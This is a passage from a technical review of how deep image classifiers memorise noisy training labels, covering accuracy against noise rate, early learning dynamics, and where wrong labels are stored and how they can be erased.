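On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls much more slowly than the noise rate rises. Increasing the share of wrong labels from 20% to 60% lowers accuracy by only 10 percentage points, from 86% to 76%.

When noise rises from 20% to 80%, the network loses 61% of its accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 31% on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has far fewer training images per class, so at 80% noise only 100 in each class keep a correct label, compared with 1,000 on CIFAR-10. Its classes are also harder to tell apart. The loss is larger even though errors on CIFAR-100 spread over more classes, which gives the correct label a larger lead over each wrong one. At 80% noise, each wrong class gets only 0.8% of the labels on CIFAR-100, compared with 8.9% on CIFAR-10.

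The shortage of correct labels may also help explain why Rolnick and colleagues reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with about 82% of labels wrong, while ResNet-34 reached 59% with 80% wrong. Rolnick and colleagues kept all the original correct labels, whereas the ResNet-34 experiment left only 10,000. The networks and training settings also differed.

Such differences can change the measured accuracy considerably. In a second set of results from Liu, Zhu and colleagues, ResNet-34 with ordinary training reaches 58.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 20% noise, almost seven points higher than in the table.

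The results are much worse when training continues until the network has fitted nearly every label. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained an 18-layer residual network (a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers) to this point on CIFAR-10 in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* They chose the replacement labels at random, so some were correct by chance.

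| Labels replaced at random | Labels still correct | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 84.4% |
| 50% | 55% | 58.5% |
| 80% | 28% | 27.3% |
| 90% | 19% | 17.2% |

Here accuracy roughly equals the share of correct labels. A classifier that gave each new picture the label of a very similar training picture would have the same accuracy, because that label would be wrong about as often as any other. Memorised errors can therefore affect predictions for new pictures too.

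At the 80% setting, this network was less than half as accurate as ResNet-34, even though fewer of its training labels were wrong. Longer training is a likely reason, since networks tend to memorise wrong labels late in training.

### The kind of error matters as much as the rate

Oyen and colleagues tested their predicted tipping points on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-32, spreading each class's wrong labels over one, two or five visually similar classes. The pattern is clear in the results for networks trained after confident learning had removed suspected errors, but the experiments did not use ordinary training.

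| Noise rate | Errors go to one class | Errors go to two classes | Errors go to five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| 60% | 21.7% | 73.1% | 81.7% |
| 80% | 4.5% | 8.0% | 50.7% |

Accuracy falls sharply once the noise rate passes the predicted thresholds of 50%, 67% and 83%. At 60% noise, accuracy ranges from 22% to 82%, depending only on how many classes the wrong labels are spread across.

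Rolnick and colleagues had found something similar on MNIST with 20 noisy labels for every correct one. They made one wrong label more and more common, and accuracy stayed close to its level under symmetric noise until that label was almost as common as the correct one. Whether the common wrong digit looked like the correct one made little difference.

Oyen and colleagues also varied which pictures got wrong labels. In simulations with artificial data points, they first gave every point the same chance of being mislabelled, so that only the choice of wrong label depended on the point. The results were statistically indistinguishable from those with class-dependent noise. The large losses at noise rates of 10% and 20% appeared only when they concentrated the errors on particular points.

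The CIFAR-10 experiments represented each picture as a set of numbers based on its appearance and made label errors depend on how close those numbers were to those of other classes. With confident learning, this made almost no difference at 20% noise and lowered accuracy by at most two points at 40%. Accuracy fell more with mixup, a method that trains on blends of pictures and their labels. At 40% noise with two wrong classes, it dropped from 86.3% to 78.3%. These experiments did not use the worst-case errors from the simulations, so they don't show how much such errors would reduce accuracy on real pictures.

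Mislabelled pictures seem to do less harm when they come from outside the dataset's classes. When Rolnick and colleagues added randomly labelled CIFAR-100 pictures to CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only about half as much as with mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures. Random pixels with random labels did not reduce accuracy. A network can probably fit labels on unfamiliar images without changing much of what it has learned about the dataset's own classes.

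### How the network's design affects the damage

Rolnick and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with 100 random labels for every correct one. Their convolutional network reached 91% accuracy, while a perceptron, which has a single layer of weights, reached about 40%. More complex networks were generally more robust in their tests.

Li and colleagues argue that a network's robustness to wrong labels depends on whether its design makes the true labels easier to learn than the wrong ones. They compared convolutional networks with multilayer perceptrons, which have no built-in way to recognise the same pattern in different parts of a picture. On ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures with 20% of labels replaced, their convolutional residual network scored 84.4% and their multilayer perceptron 51.8%.

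They then made a task that favours the multilayer perceptron by colouring one pixel pink in each CIFAR-10 picture and using that pixel's position as the label. Both types of network could learn this task perfectly from enough clean examples, but the perceptron needed far fewer. With 80% of the labels replaced at random, the perceptron scored 97.6%, while a nine-layer convolutional network scored 10.2%.

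In another test, the correct label depended on a pixel's position, but the wrong labels named what the picture showed, such as "cat". When half the pictures had wrong labels, the perceptron scored 90.5% and the convolutional network 68.1%. When 75% did, they scored 60.2% and 27.0%. The convolutional network was good at recognising objects, which made these errors easier for it to learn. Being good at recognising objects can therefore make a network more or less robust, depending on whether the correct labels or the errors follow what the pictures show.

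This explanation doesn't fully account for clean test accuracy on ordinary pictures. With 80% of CIFAR-10 labels replaced, the multilayer perceptron scored 32.5% and the residual network 27.3%, even though the residual network is better suited to the task. Li and colleagues argue that a network can learn useful features even when its final accuracy is low. They trained a simple classifier on each network's internal features, using correct labels for 10% of the data. At most noise rates, the convolutional networks' features gave better results than the perceptrons' features.

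The training algorithm also affects how much accuracy is lost. *Critical Influence of Overparameterization on Sharpness-aware Minimization* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary gradient descent with sharpness-aware minimization, which seeks weights where small changes barely affect the loss. At the highest rate of wrong labels tested, the accuracy advantage of sharpness-aware minimization grew from 5 percentage points in small networks to nearly 50 in large ones.

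### Pretrained networks

Many developers now fine-tune a network, meaning they take one already trained on another large dataset and train it further on their own images. Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that fine-tuning can greatly reduce the damage from wrong labels, but it doesn't always.

Moturu and colleagues took a vision transformer (a network that divides each picture into patches and compares them) pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise. When they adjusted only the last two layers, accuracy fell from 81.0% with clean labels to 74.7% at 50% noise. In a separate set of runs at 80% noise, it was 66.6%, compared with 20.2% for the ResNet-34 trained from scratch. When they adjusted every layer, accuracy fell from 74.9% with clean labels to 46.3% at 50% noise and varied widely between runs.

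With most of its layers fixed, the network is less able to memorise individual pictures. It also starts with features learned from ImageNet, whose labels the researchers did not corrupt. Many of those features are useful for CIFAR-100, so the network has less to learn from the noisy labels.

*Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* also tests a pretrained network on CIFAR-100.

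In that 2025 paper, an ordinary fine-tuned ResNet-50 reaches 75.5% accuracy at 20% symmetric noise, 59.4% at 40% and 41.1% at 60%. Its lead over the ResNet-34 trained from scratch shrinks from 24 points to 5 as the noise increases, although the two networks also differ in size and training. At 40% noise, accuracy is 58.8% when the errors depend on the picture, almost the same as with symmetric noise, and 53.4% when the errors are swaps between similar classes.

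A transformer's design still affects how well it tolerates wrong labels after pretraining. In *Balancing Accuracy, Calibration, and Efficiency in Active Learning with Vision Transformers*, Mots'oehli, Mogale and Baek (2025) fine-tuned seven pretrained transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with up to 90% symmetric noise. A large vision transformer with coarse patches did best, ahead of an equally deep one with finer patches. Swin transformers, which compare patches within small windows, were less robust at every noise rate.

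Fixed features gave much less protection on medical images. In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) trained a small two-layer classifier to sort photographs of skin lesions into eight diagnoses, using features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision model whose weights they left unchanged. Accuracy, averaged equally over the diagnoses, fell from 68.4% with clean labels to 45.4% at 40% symmetric noise. It fell to 53.6% when the errors swapped similar diagnoses.

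Symmetric noise may have done more damage here because some diagnoses are much rarer than others. The dataset has 12,875 pictures of the most common diagnosis and 239 of the rarest. If 40% of the pictures of each diagnosis get wrong labels, spread evenly over the other seven diagnoses, about 736 pictures of the most common diagnosis end up with the rarest label. Only about 143 pictures of the rarest diagnosis keep that label, so the wrong pictures outnumber the right ones about five to one, even though the correct label is still the most common one for pictures of every diagnosis.

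Li and Wang also tried a single-layer classifier on the same features. Its accuracy still fell from 62.2% to 40.9% at 40% symmetric noise, so wrong labels can do serious damage even to a classifier with far less capacity to memorise individual pictures.

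## Following predictions on mislabelled pictures during training

Researchers who add label errors themselves know both the true label and the given label of every mislabelled picture. After each epoch they can check whether the network predicts the true label, the given label or some third class. Most such records show the network predicting the true label first and the given label later. Two studies from 2026 complicate this account.

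### True label first, given label later

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) argued in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones. In one test, they trained a small network for one epoch 100 times, each time from different random starting weights. The network classified many real pictures correctly almost every time or incorrectly almost every time. When they replaced the pictures with random pixels, how often each example was classified correctly varied no more than chance would predict. They suggested that the easy pictures fit patterns that a network reliably learns within the first epoch.

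They also replaced 20% to 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 at random. Accuracy on held-out pictures peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell. As the network went on to fit the random labels, more held-out pictures ended up very close to a boundary between classes, where a change too small to notice would alter the prediction. Fitting the random labels apparently required more complicated boundaries. But these curves describe whole datasets and don't show what the network predicted for the mislabelled pictures.

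Liu and colleagues did record those predictions in the CIFAR-10 experiment with 40% noise described earlier. Their ResNet-34 first predicted the true label for many of the mislabelled pictures, then switched to the wrong labels it had been given. Galatolo, Nilsson and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021), with the same type of network and 20% symmetric noise. Their network had memorised almost all the wrong labels by epoch 50.

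The most detailed figures come from MNIST. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a multilayer perceptron with about 670,000 weights for 200 epochs. The noise was symmetric, and every changed label was wrong. Each figure in the table is an average over ten runs.

| Noise rate | Mislabelled pictures given their true label at epoch 5 | Mislabelled pictures given their wrong label at epoch 200 | Best clean test accuracy | Final clean test accuracy |
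|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 97.4% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 96.2% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

At epoch 5, the network's prediction matched the wrong label for at most 3% of the mislabelled pictures. It predicted the correct digit for most of them, even when four in five labels were wrong. The network began memorising the wrong labels around epochs 10 to 12 and had memorised half of them by around epochs 18 to 23.

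The network's predictions on mislabelled pictures didn't all switch directly from the true label to the given one. At 80% label noise, around epoch 16, the network predicted a digit that matched neither label for 36% of these pictures. By epoch 200, that share had fallen to 3%.

Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, before memorisation was measurable, then fell as memorisation progressed. It ended close to the share of training labels that were correct, as it did for Li and colleagues' 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

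A developer could avoid most of this loss by stopping training at the right moment. Baygorrea and Gomes found that training to the end left accuracy 12 to 66 percentage points below that of the best epoch, depending on the noise rate. Stopping when accuracy peaked on 1,000 held-out pictures left it at most 2 points below, even though the labels of those pictures were as noisy as the training labels. A rule called Label Wave, which needs no held-out pictures, did about as well. It counts the training pictures whose predicted class changes from one epoch to the next, and stops training when that count reaches its first low point.

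### When a matching prediction is not memorisation

A network can predict a mislabelled picture's wrong label without having memorised it, for example because it confuses look-alikes such as the sidewinder and the horned viper.

Baygorrea and Gomes estimated how often the network's prediction matches a wrong label by accident. For a 3 labelled 8, the chance of an accidental match is the share of all training 3s, whatever their labels, that the network classifies as 8. The average of these chances over the mislabelled pictures is the match rate to expect if the network's predictions don't depend on which pictures have wrong labels.

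With symmetric noise of up to 80%, this chance level was at most about 2% after one epoch. It was much higher with pair noise, where every mislabelled 3 was labelled 4, every mislabelled 4 was labelled 5, and so on. At a 40% noise rate, the network predicted the given label for 21% of the mislabelled pictures after one epoch, but the chance level was already 19% because the network had started to confuse each digit with the next one, even in correctly labelled pictures. Correcting for chance moved the point at which the network reached 10% memorisation from about epoch 2 to about epoch 7.

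Accidental matches also make it hard to interpret results on image-dependent noise, which often affects pictures that look like another class. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (2020) reports that early learning is less pronounced with such noise. In its MNIST experiments, test accuracy falls from very early in training. The paper also finds that the output for a picture's true label can rise high and fluctuate before the network settles on the wrong label. The epoch at which this happens varies widely between pictures.

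Human labelling errors seem to behave similarly. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) introduced CIFAR-10N, a set of labels that Mechanical Turk workers gave to the CIFAR-10 training pictures. The paper compares a ResNet-34 trained on these labels with one trained on artificial errors that had the same transition matrix. A picture counted as memorised if the network gave any class a probability above 95%. By this measure, the network memorised wrong labels more easily when the errors were human, which the paper attributes to people mislabelling ambiguous or misleading pictures.

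That measure can't show whether a network learned an error from a particular picture or would have made it anyway. In either case, the network is less likely to predict the true label early in training, which makes any method that uses those early predictions to correct labels less reliable.

### How quickly a network fits a new wrong label

Researchers can also take a network that has finished training, add one mislabelled picture, and count how many steps the network takes to learn the wrong label. Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) did this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* with two copies of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network. The copy trained on CIFAR-10 with its original labels had a test accuracy of 95.36%, compared with 58.35% for the copy trained with 50% label noise.

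The researchers then trained each network only on a picture of a deer with the randomly assigned label "cat". The less accurate network switched to predicting "cat" after two steps, while the more accurate one kept predicting "deer" and took 99 steps to switch. But the more accurate networks typically learned new pictures faster when the labels were correct.

A network that is confident in the true class starts with a large gap between its deer and cat scores, and training has to close that gap before the prediction changes. The delay probably doesn't happen because the wrong label pulls weakly on an accurate network, since the pull grows with the network's confidence in the true class.

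This test is slow to repeat throughout training, so Forouzesh and colleagues designed a faster one. They gave random labels to a small batch of pictures, took one training step on it, and measured how much the loss on that batch fell. They then discarded the step and continued normal training. The average drop over the course of training, which they call susceptibility, is large when a network readily fits random labels.

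Measuring susceptibility requires no true labels, but it had a correlation of 0.88 with memorisation of the wrong labels already in the training set, across various convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise. The researchers also used susceptibility to choose between trained networks, keeping those with low susceptibility and high accuracy on the given labels. These networks had an average test accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 77.9% for networks chosen using the true labels.

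These results show that accuracy is correlated with slower fitting of wrong labels, but not that one causes the other. The less accurate GoogLeNet had already trained on thousands of wrong labels, which may have both lowered its accuracy and made the next wrong label easier to fit.

### Large networks that stay accurate after memorising

In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) tested whether memorising wrong labels always reduces accuracy on new pictures. If it did, the best time to stop training would always be before the network had fitted those labels. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 2,800 pictures of each from CIFAR-10 with their original labels, plus 1,400 pictures of automobiles randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". Nothing in a picture of an automobile indicates which label it has, so a network can fit those labels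 only by memorising them.

The researchers compared networks of different depths, with roughly 1, 10 or 100 adjustable weights per training picture. They trained most of them for 1,500 epochs and tested them on 2,000 new pictures of cats and dogs. In smaller or shallower networks, test accuracy followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling as they fitted the automobile labels. The larger, deeper networks reached their best test accuracy only after they had fitted every automobile label, and it hardly fell afterwards.

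The pattern also held under a more typical training procedure, with cross-entropy loss, randomly cropped and flipped pictures, and a learning rate that fell over time. Five networks, each with about 2.7 million weights, fitted all the automobile labels and stayed close to their best test accuracy for the rest of training. The researchers also varied the share of automobiles from zero to 80% with a residual network. More automobiles meant fewer correctly labelled cats and dogs, so the accuracy the network reached varied considerably, but it still didn't decline substantially late in training.

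Mislabelled pictures of automobiles are an unusually mild form of label noise for this task, because the test contains no automobiles. Rolnick and colleagues had already found that mislabelled pictures did less harm when they came from outside a dataset's classes.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore ran a control in which they replaced the automobiles with more cats and dogs that had random labels. With the more typical training procedure, the networks again fitted every random label and stayed close to their best accuracy. With the original procedure, the deeper networks with 10 or 100 weights per picture still peaked in accuracy after fitting all the random labels. Their accuracy then fell less than that of the shallow networks, but some designs still declined visibly.

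Although 20% of the control's training labels were random, only about 10% were wrong, because with two classes about half of random labels are correct by chance. The control is therefore a milder test than it may seem, and the paper doesn't repeat it with more random labels. At much higher noise rates, with ten classes, Li and colleagues' 18-layer network was very inaccurate once it had fitted nearly every label, so large networks may sometimes need early stopping.

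Still, the results are an exception to the standard account. Theories of shallow networks, such as the one in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025), predict that accuracy will eventually fall as a network memorises wrong labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová derive a simplified model in which accuracy need not fall, but they do not explain why deep networks behave this way.

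Arpit and colleagues suggested one possible reason in 2017. On noisy versions of MNIST, they found that larger networks gave the best accuracy on held-out pictures, and proposed that extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the real data. They found no such benefit with random labels on CIFAR-10.

### Wrong labels fitted before right ones

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, report the opposite learning order. Their main task was modular arithmetic, in which the network received two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and had to output the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They trained two-layer networks on half of all possible pairs, after replacing some of the training answers with random wrong ones.

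Early in training, the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the correct ones. This happened with several training algorithms and in networks of different sizes, and the gap was larger when fewer answers were wrong. Accidental matches can't explain the faster fitting, because they would be rare with 113 possible answers.

The researchers used full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole training set. They split the gradient into a part from the correct answers and a part from the wrong ones, and found that the two partly opposed each other at the start. Each update still reduced the loss on both groups, but the reduction per example was larger for the wrong answers. Most image classifiers are trained on small batches, so each update uses different wrong answers, and a change that helps the network fit one set generally doesn't help it fit the next. Liu and Lu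 therefore expect the effect to weaken or disappear in such training.

The task may also matter. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so at first it treats 5 as no more similar to 6 than to 90. Until it learns the rule, a correct answer to one sum helps it little with others. But in a set of dog pictures, each correct label helps the network classify similar dogs from the start.

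Arithmetic doesn't always produce the reversed order. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes a language model trained on addition problems, some of which were labelled with wrong answers. By step 4,000, the model correctly answered nearly 100% of the mislabelled problems, and it began to memorise their wrong answers only later. The two studies used different tasks and networks, so we can't tell from them which difference reversed the order.

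To test whether the effect extends to images, Liu and Lu trained a three-layer network on MNIST, again with full-batch updates. The table shows how often its predictions matched the given labels. The last column is the match rate expected by chance, calculated from their results assuming the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine digits.

| Noise rate | Epoch | Correctly labelled pictures matched | Mislabelled pictures matched | Mislabelled matches expected by chance |
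|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.9% | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 2 | 46.3% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 1 | 2.9% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| 20% | 2 | 48.1% | 5.7% | 5.8% |

The measured rates at both epochs are almost exactly what chance predicts, even though predictions at epoch 1 match the wrong labels more often than the true ones. With full-batch training, an epoch is a single update, and after one update the network misclassified 97% of the correctly labelled pictures. If it misclassified the mislabelled pictures equally often, each wrong prediction would have a one in nine chance of matching the random wrong label, giving a match rate of 10.8%.

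Liu and Lu interpret the first epoch as a brief head start for the wrong labels, but stress that these labels are not easier to learn in the long run. Their figures are equally consistent with a network that had memorised nothing, so this check doesn't show that the reversed order occurs with pictures, although it is well documented for modular arithmetic.

### Naming a training picture and classifying new ones

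In the MNIST experiments by Baygorrea and Gomes, a network's accuracy on mislabelled training pictures and its clean test accuracy were both high at epoch 5 and low by epoch 200, at least at the higher noise rates. The two accuracies need not move together in general.

In the control by Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, when a large network had fitted all 1,400 random labels, it was giving the wrong answer for roughly 700 cats and dogs in its training set. Yet its accuracy on new cats and dogs was at or near its best. The automobile experiment can't show whether a network correctly identifies mislabelled pictures, because neither "cat" nor "dog" is a true label for an automobile.

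In the replication by Galatolo and colleagues, networks trained the ordinary way with 20% label noise had a final accuracy of 72% to 74% on new pictures, compared with 82% to 84% without added errors. The networks trained with noise memorised nearly all the wrong labels in the training set but still classified most new pictures correctly.

A network can also recognise what a picture shows and still label it incorrectly. Baygorrea and Gomes gave every MNIST training picture a random wrong label. The trained network labelled only 0.5% of new pictures correctly, far below the 10% expected from guessing. It must have learned to tell the digits apart to avoid the correct answer so consistently. When the researchers drew each label at random from all ten digits, including the correct one, accuracy was 10.1%, no better than guessing, as Zhang and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10.

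The evidence for early learning is strong when errors are spread evenly over the classes and the network trains from scratch in small batches. Under those conditions, image classifiers on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 predicted the true label for many or most mislabelled pictures before memorising the given labels. The evidence is weaker for errors that depend on the picture, including human mistakes, which networks seem to learn sooner. Accuracy on new pictures does not always fall once memorisation begins. It did not fall for large, deep networks trained with a modest share of wrong labels.

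## Interventions inside trained networks: where a wrong label is stored

A network that has memorised a wrong label must store it somewhere in its weights. Its predictions don't show where, so researchers either read the outputs of its inner layers or alter part of the trained network and see which predictions change.

### Reading the inner layers

Each layer of a network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, used activations to estimate how early a network reaches its final prediction. At each layer, they found the 30 training pictures whose activations were closest to those of the picture being tested, and took the most common label among them as that layer's prediction. A picture's prediction depth is the earliest layer at which this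 prediction matches the network's final one and continues to match in every later layer.

Prediction depth was small for typical pictures and large for mislabelled or confusing ones. When the researchers randomised 40% of CIFAR-10's training labels, the votes for many mislabelled pictures matched the true label in earlier layers and switched to the given label in later ones. Predictions usually change in the same order during training.

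*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021) measured how well each layer's activations separated the classes in VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 with half the labels shuffled. After the network had memorised the wrong labels, its early layers still grouped mislabelled pictures by their true class, and only the last few layers grouped them by the given label. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also reports that the true labels can be recovered from the inner layers of networks that have memorised wrong ones, without changing the weights.

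Results like these led many researchers to conclude that early layers learn general features and late layers memorise. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) still relies on this view and searches for wrong labels in the activations of intermediate layers. It argues that early layers memorise less because gradients shrink as they propagate back through the network. But Stephenson and colleagues measured the gradients in VGG-16 and found they did not vanish in the early layers.

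A vote among 30 similar pictures could also miss a memorised label. If an early layer encoded the label "cat" for one dog picture as a small change in a few activations, the picture's closest neighbours would still be other dog pictures, and the vote would still be "dog".

### Altering one layer at a time

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested the late-layer view by changing trained networks. They used two residual networks and a vision transformer, trained on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographed house numbers). In most experiments they gave 10% of the training pictures a random wrong label.

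Maini and colleagues began by comparing the gradients from correctly labelled and mislabelled pictures. In every layer, the mislabelled 10% contributed about as much to the size of the gradient as all the other pictures together. The two gradients also pointed in nearly opposite directions while the network was memorising. They took this as a sign that fitting wrong labels may do harm, contrary to theories of benign overfitting, in which a network fits wrong labels without losing accuracy on new pictures.

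But some of this pattern is expected whenever training nears a balance. The total gradient is then close to zero, so the two groups' contributions must be roughly equal and opposite, however many pictures are in each. They were almost equal even when only 1% of labels were wrong. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about where a network stores wrong labels, except that no layer stood out.

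The next test was rewinding, which means replacing one layer's weights with its weights from earlier in training. Rewinding the last layers to a point before memorisation had little effect on the memorised predictions, though it should have erased the wrong labels if those layers stored them. The layers that did matter varied with the network and the dataset, and the same layers also mattered for correctly labelled pictures.

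Stephenson and colleagues had found that rewinding only the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 recovered more than 90% of the test accuracy that early stopping would have given. The two results may be compatible, because Stephenson and colleagues measured accuracy on new pictures, while Maini and colleagues measured agreement with wrong labels in the training set. The two studies also used different networks, datasets and noise rates.

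Maini and colleagues then reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze all the others, and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled pictures only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again predicted nearly all the wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to reproduce them.

This test can show only that a layer is unnecessary. If the wrong predictions don't return, the retrained layer may have found another way to fit the correct labels. For one layer of the MNIST network, agreement with the wrong labels rose above 70% during retraining but ended below 10%. The test also replaces only one layer at a time, so it can't rule out that several late layers hold copies of the same information.

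### About five neurons

Maini and colleagues next looked for the individual neurons behind each prediction. In a convolutional network, they counted each channel, the output of one pattern detector across the entire picture, as one neuron.

For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, researchers searched for the neuron whose removal would most increase the loss on that picture while doing little harm to others. They set its output to zero and repeated the search until the prediction changed. On average, they had to zero 5.1 neurons to change the memorised prediction for a mislabelled picture, compared with 15.7 to change the prediction for a correctly labelled one. In both groups, the neurons were scattered over several layers in much the same pattern.

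The count can also help find labelling errors. Given one mislabelled and one correctly labelled picture, it ranks the mislabelled one as more suspicious 89% of the time. The figure was 87% for a score based on how late the network learned each picture, and 93% for one based on how quickly the network forgot each picture.

It's less clear that the five neurons store the label. A memorised prediction has to outweigh everything in the picture that points to the true class, so it may be easier to overturn no matter where the label is stored. The search also stopped as soon as the prediction changed, even if the new prediction wasn't the true class.

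Later studies also found that memorisation isn't limited to the last layers, but its location seems to depend on the network and the task. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that the neurons most important for memorising pictures from minority groups were spread over several early layers. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, tracked how much each layer's activations changed during training. The layers of a vision transformer changed together as the network began to memorise, but those of a residual network did not.

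*Reason to Rote* studied a language model trained on addition. When the researchers restored neurons' activations to what they were before memorisation, the model stopped recalling many wrong answers and again solved all the new problems. Doing this had less effect in the lower layers than in the later ones.

Liu and Lu found that memorised answers and general knowledge can share neurons. They trained networks on modular addition with 80% of the answers wrong. The weights attached to each neuron formed a mixture of waves, and keeping only the strongest wave in each neuron gave almost perfect accuracy on new sums. Sorting whole neurons into "general" and "memorising" groups worked less well. They based the wave filter on a known formula for solving modular addition, and there is no such formula for recognising objects in images.

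### Example-tied dropout

Maini and colleagues also tried to decide in advance where a network would memorise. Ordinary dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step. Example-tied dropout keeps some neurons in every layer always active and assigns each training picture a fixed, random selection of the rest, which can overlap with the selections for other pictures. When the network trains on a picture, only the always-active neurons and that picture's selection are switched on.

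Shared neurons receive gradients from every picture, so they tend to learn patterns that many pictures have in common. A picture's own neurons can learn whatever is peculiar to it, including a wrong label. After training, the researchers remove the neurons that aren't shared. Hu and colleagues similarly add parameters for each example, but they add them to the network's output rather than inside the network.

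The table shows the results for a nine-layer residual network with 10% label noise, before and after the researchers removed those neurons.

| Dataset | Agreement with wrong labels | Accuracy on correctly labelled training pictures | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

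Having fewer active neurons does not by itself explain the drop in agreement. On CIFAR-10, a network with ordinary dropout and another with most of its connections removed still fitted more than 99% of the wrong labels.

The CIFAR-10 result also held across 12 combinations of shared and picture-specific neurons, where agreement with the wrong labels stayed between 2.8% and 6.9%. Making a larger share of neurons always active preserved more of the correct labels, but also more of the wrong ones.

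### Does the network name the true class?

A network that stops predicting a wrong label doesn't necessarily predict the true class. Maini and colleagues reported only how often predictions matched the wrong labels, not how often they matched the true ones.

Their figures suggest that the CIFAR-10 network had forgotten most of the wrong labels. It misclassified 17.3% of test pictures. If it made errors equally often on the mislabelled training pictures, and spread them evenly over the nine incorrect classes, it would match the random wrong labels about 1.9% of the time by chance. It actually matched them 3.1% of the time, which is not far above chance. If the network treated these pictures like new ones, it would also name the true class for most of them, but this needs to be measured directly.

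Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues made that measurement in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025). They corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures in one of three ways: giving them random wrong labels, swapping the labels of two classes, or adding a small visual pattern to each picture and labelling them all as one class. They then counted how often the trained network assigned the corrupted pictures to their true class. The table gives averages over the three kinds of corruption.

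| Network | True class named for corrupted pictures | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full size | 15.2% | 90.9% |
| Ordinary, half size | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Example-tied dropout, half size after removal | 57.0% | 88.0% |
| Ordinary, half size, then REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Example-tied dropout recovered the true class for many pictures with random label errors, and did so more often than a smaller network. It failed when all the corrupted pictures shared a visual pattern, because the network could learn that pattern from many pictures at once and so stored the error in the shared neurons. A consistent labelling mistake, such as many sidewinders labelled as horned vipers, might survive in the same way.

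The benefit also depended on the network. A vision transformer trained on SVHN with example-tied dropout predicted the true class 59.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% for an ordinary transformer of the same size.

Schoepf and colleagues designed REM to handle shared errors as well. It starts with a trained network and, unlike example-tied dropout, needs a list of at least some of the corrupted pictures in the training set. It adds new neurons and trains the original ones to forget the listed labels. It then retrains the whole network while steering the corrupted pictures towards the new neurons, and finally discards those neurons. The figures in the table are averages over lists containing between 10% and 100% of the corrupted pictures.

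In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) recovered true classes by editing weights directly. They trained an 86-million-weight vision transformer on ImageNet after giving random labels to 10% of the training pictures. They then separated general from memorised information using curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends when the weights change in a particular direction.

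A change that affects how the network handles many pictures has high curvature on average. One that affects only a single memorised picture may have high curvature for that picture, but its average is low because it hardly affects the others. Merullo and colleagues split the weights in the first and last of the network's 12 blocks into components and removed those with the lowest average curvature. They compared this with an edit that kept the largest components regardless of curvature. The fourth column is calculated from the second and third.

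| Network | Wrong label repeated | True class named | Another class named | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 81.6% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 67.0% |
| Largest components kept | 3.5% | 58.9% | 37.6% | 67.8% |
| High-curvature components kept | 3.5% | 66.5% | 30.0% | 71.7% |

Both edits cut repetition of the wrong labels to 3.5%, but the curvature edit restored the true class more often. Measuring only agreement with the wrong labels would not have shown this difference. The curvature edit did not undo all the damage, since the same kind of network reached 77.2% when trained without the added errors.

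Calculating the curvature required no labels, but the researchers used the known errors to choose which layers to edit. Neither edit involved further training, so the network must still have held the information needed to recognise these pictures after memorising their wrong labels.

### Measuring how much label noise a network stores

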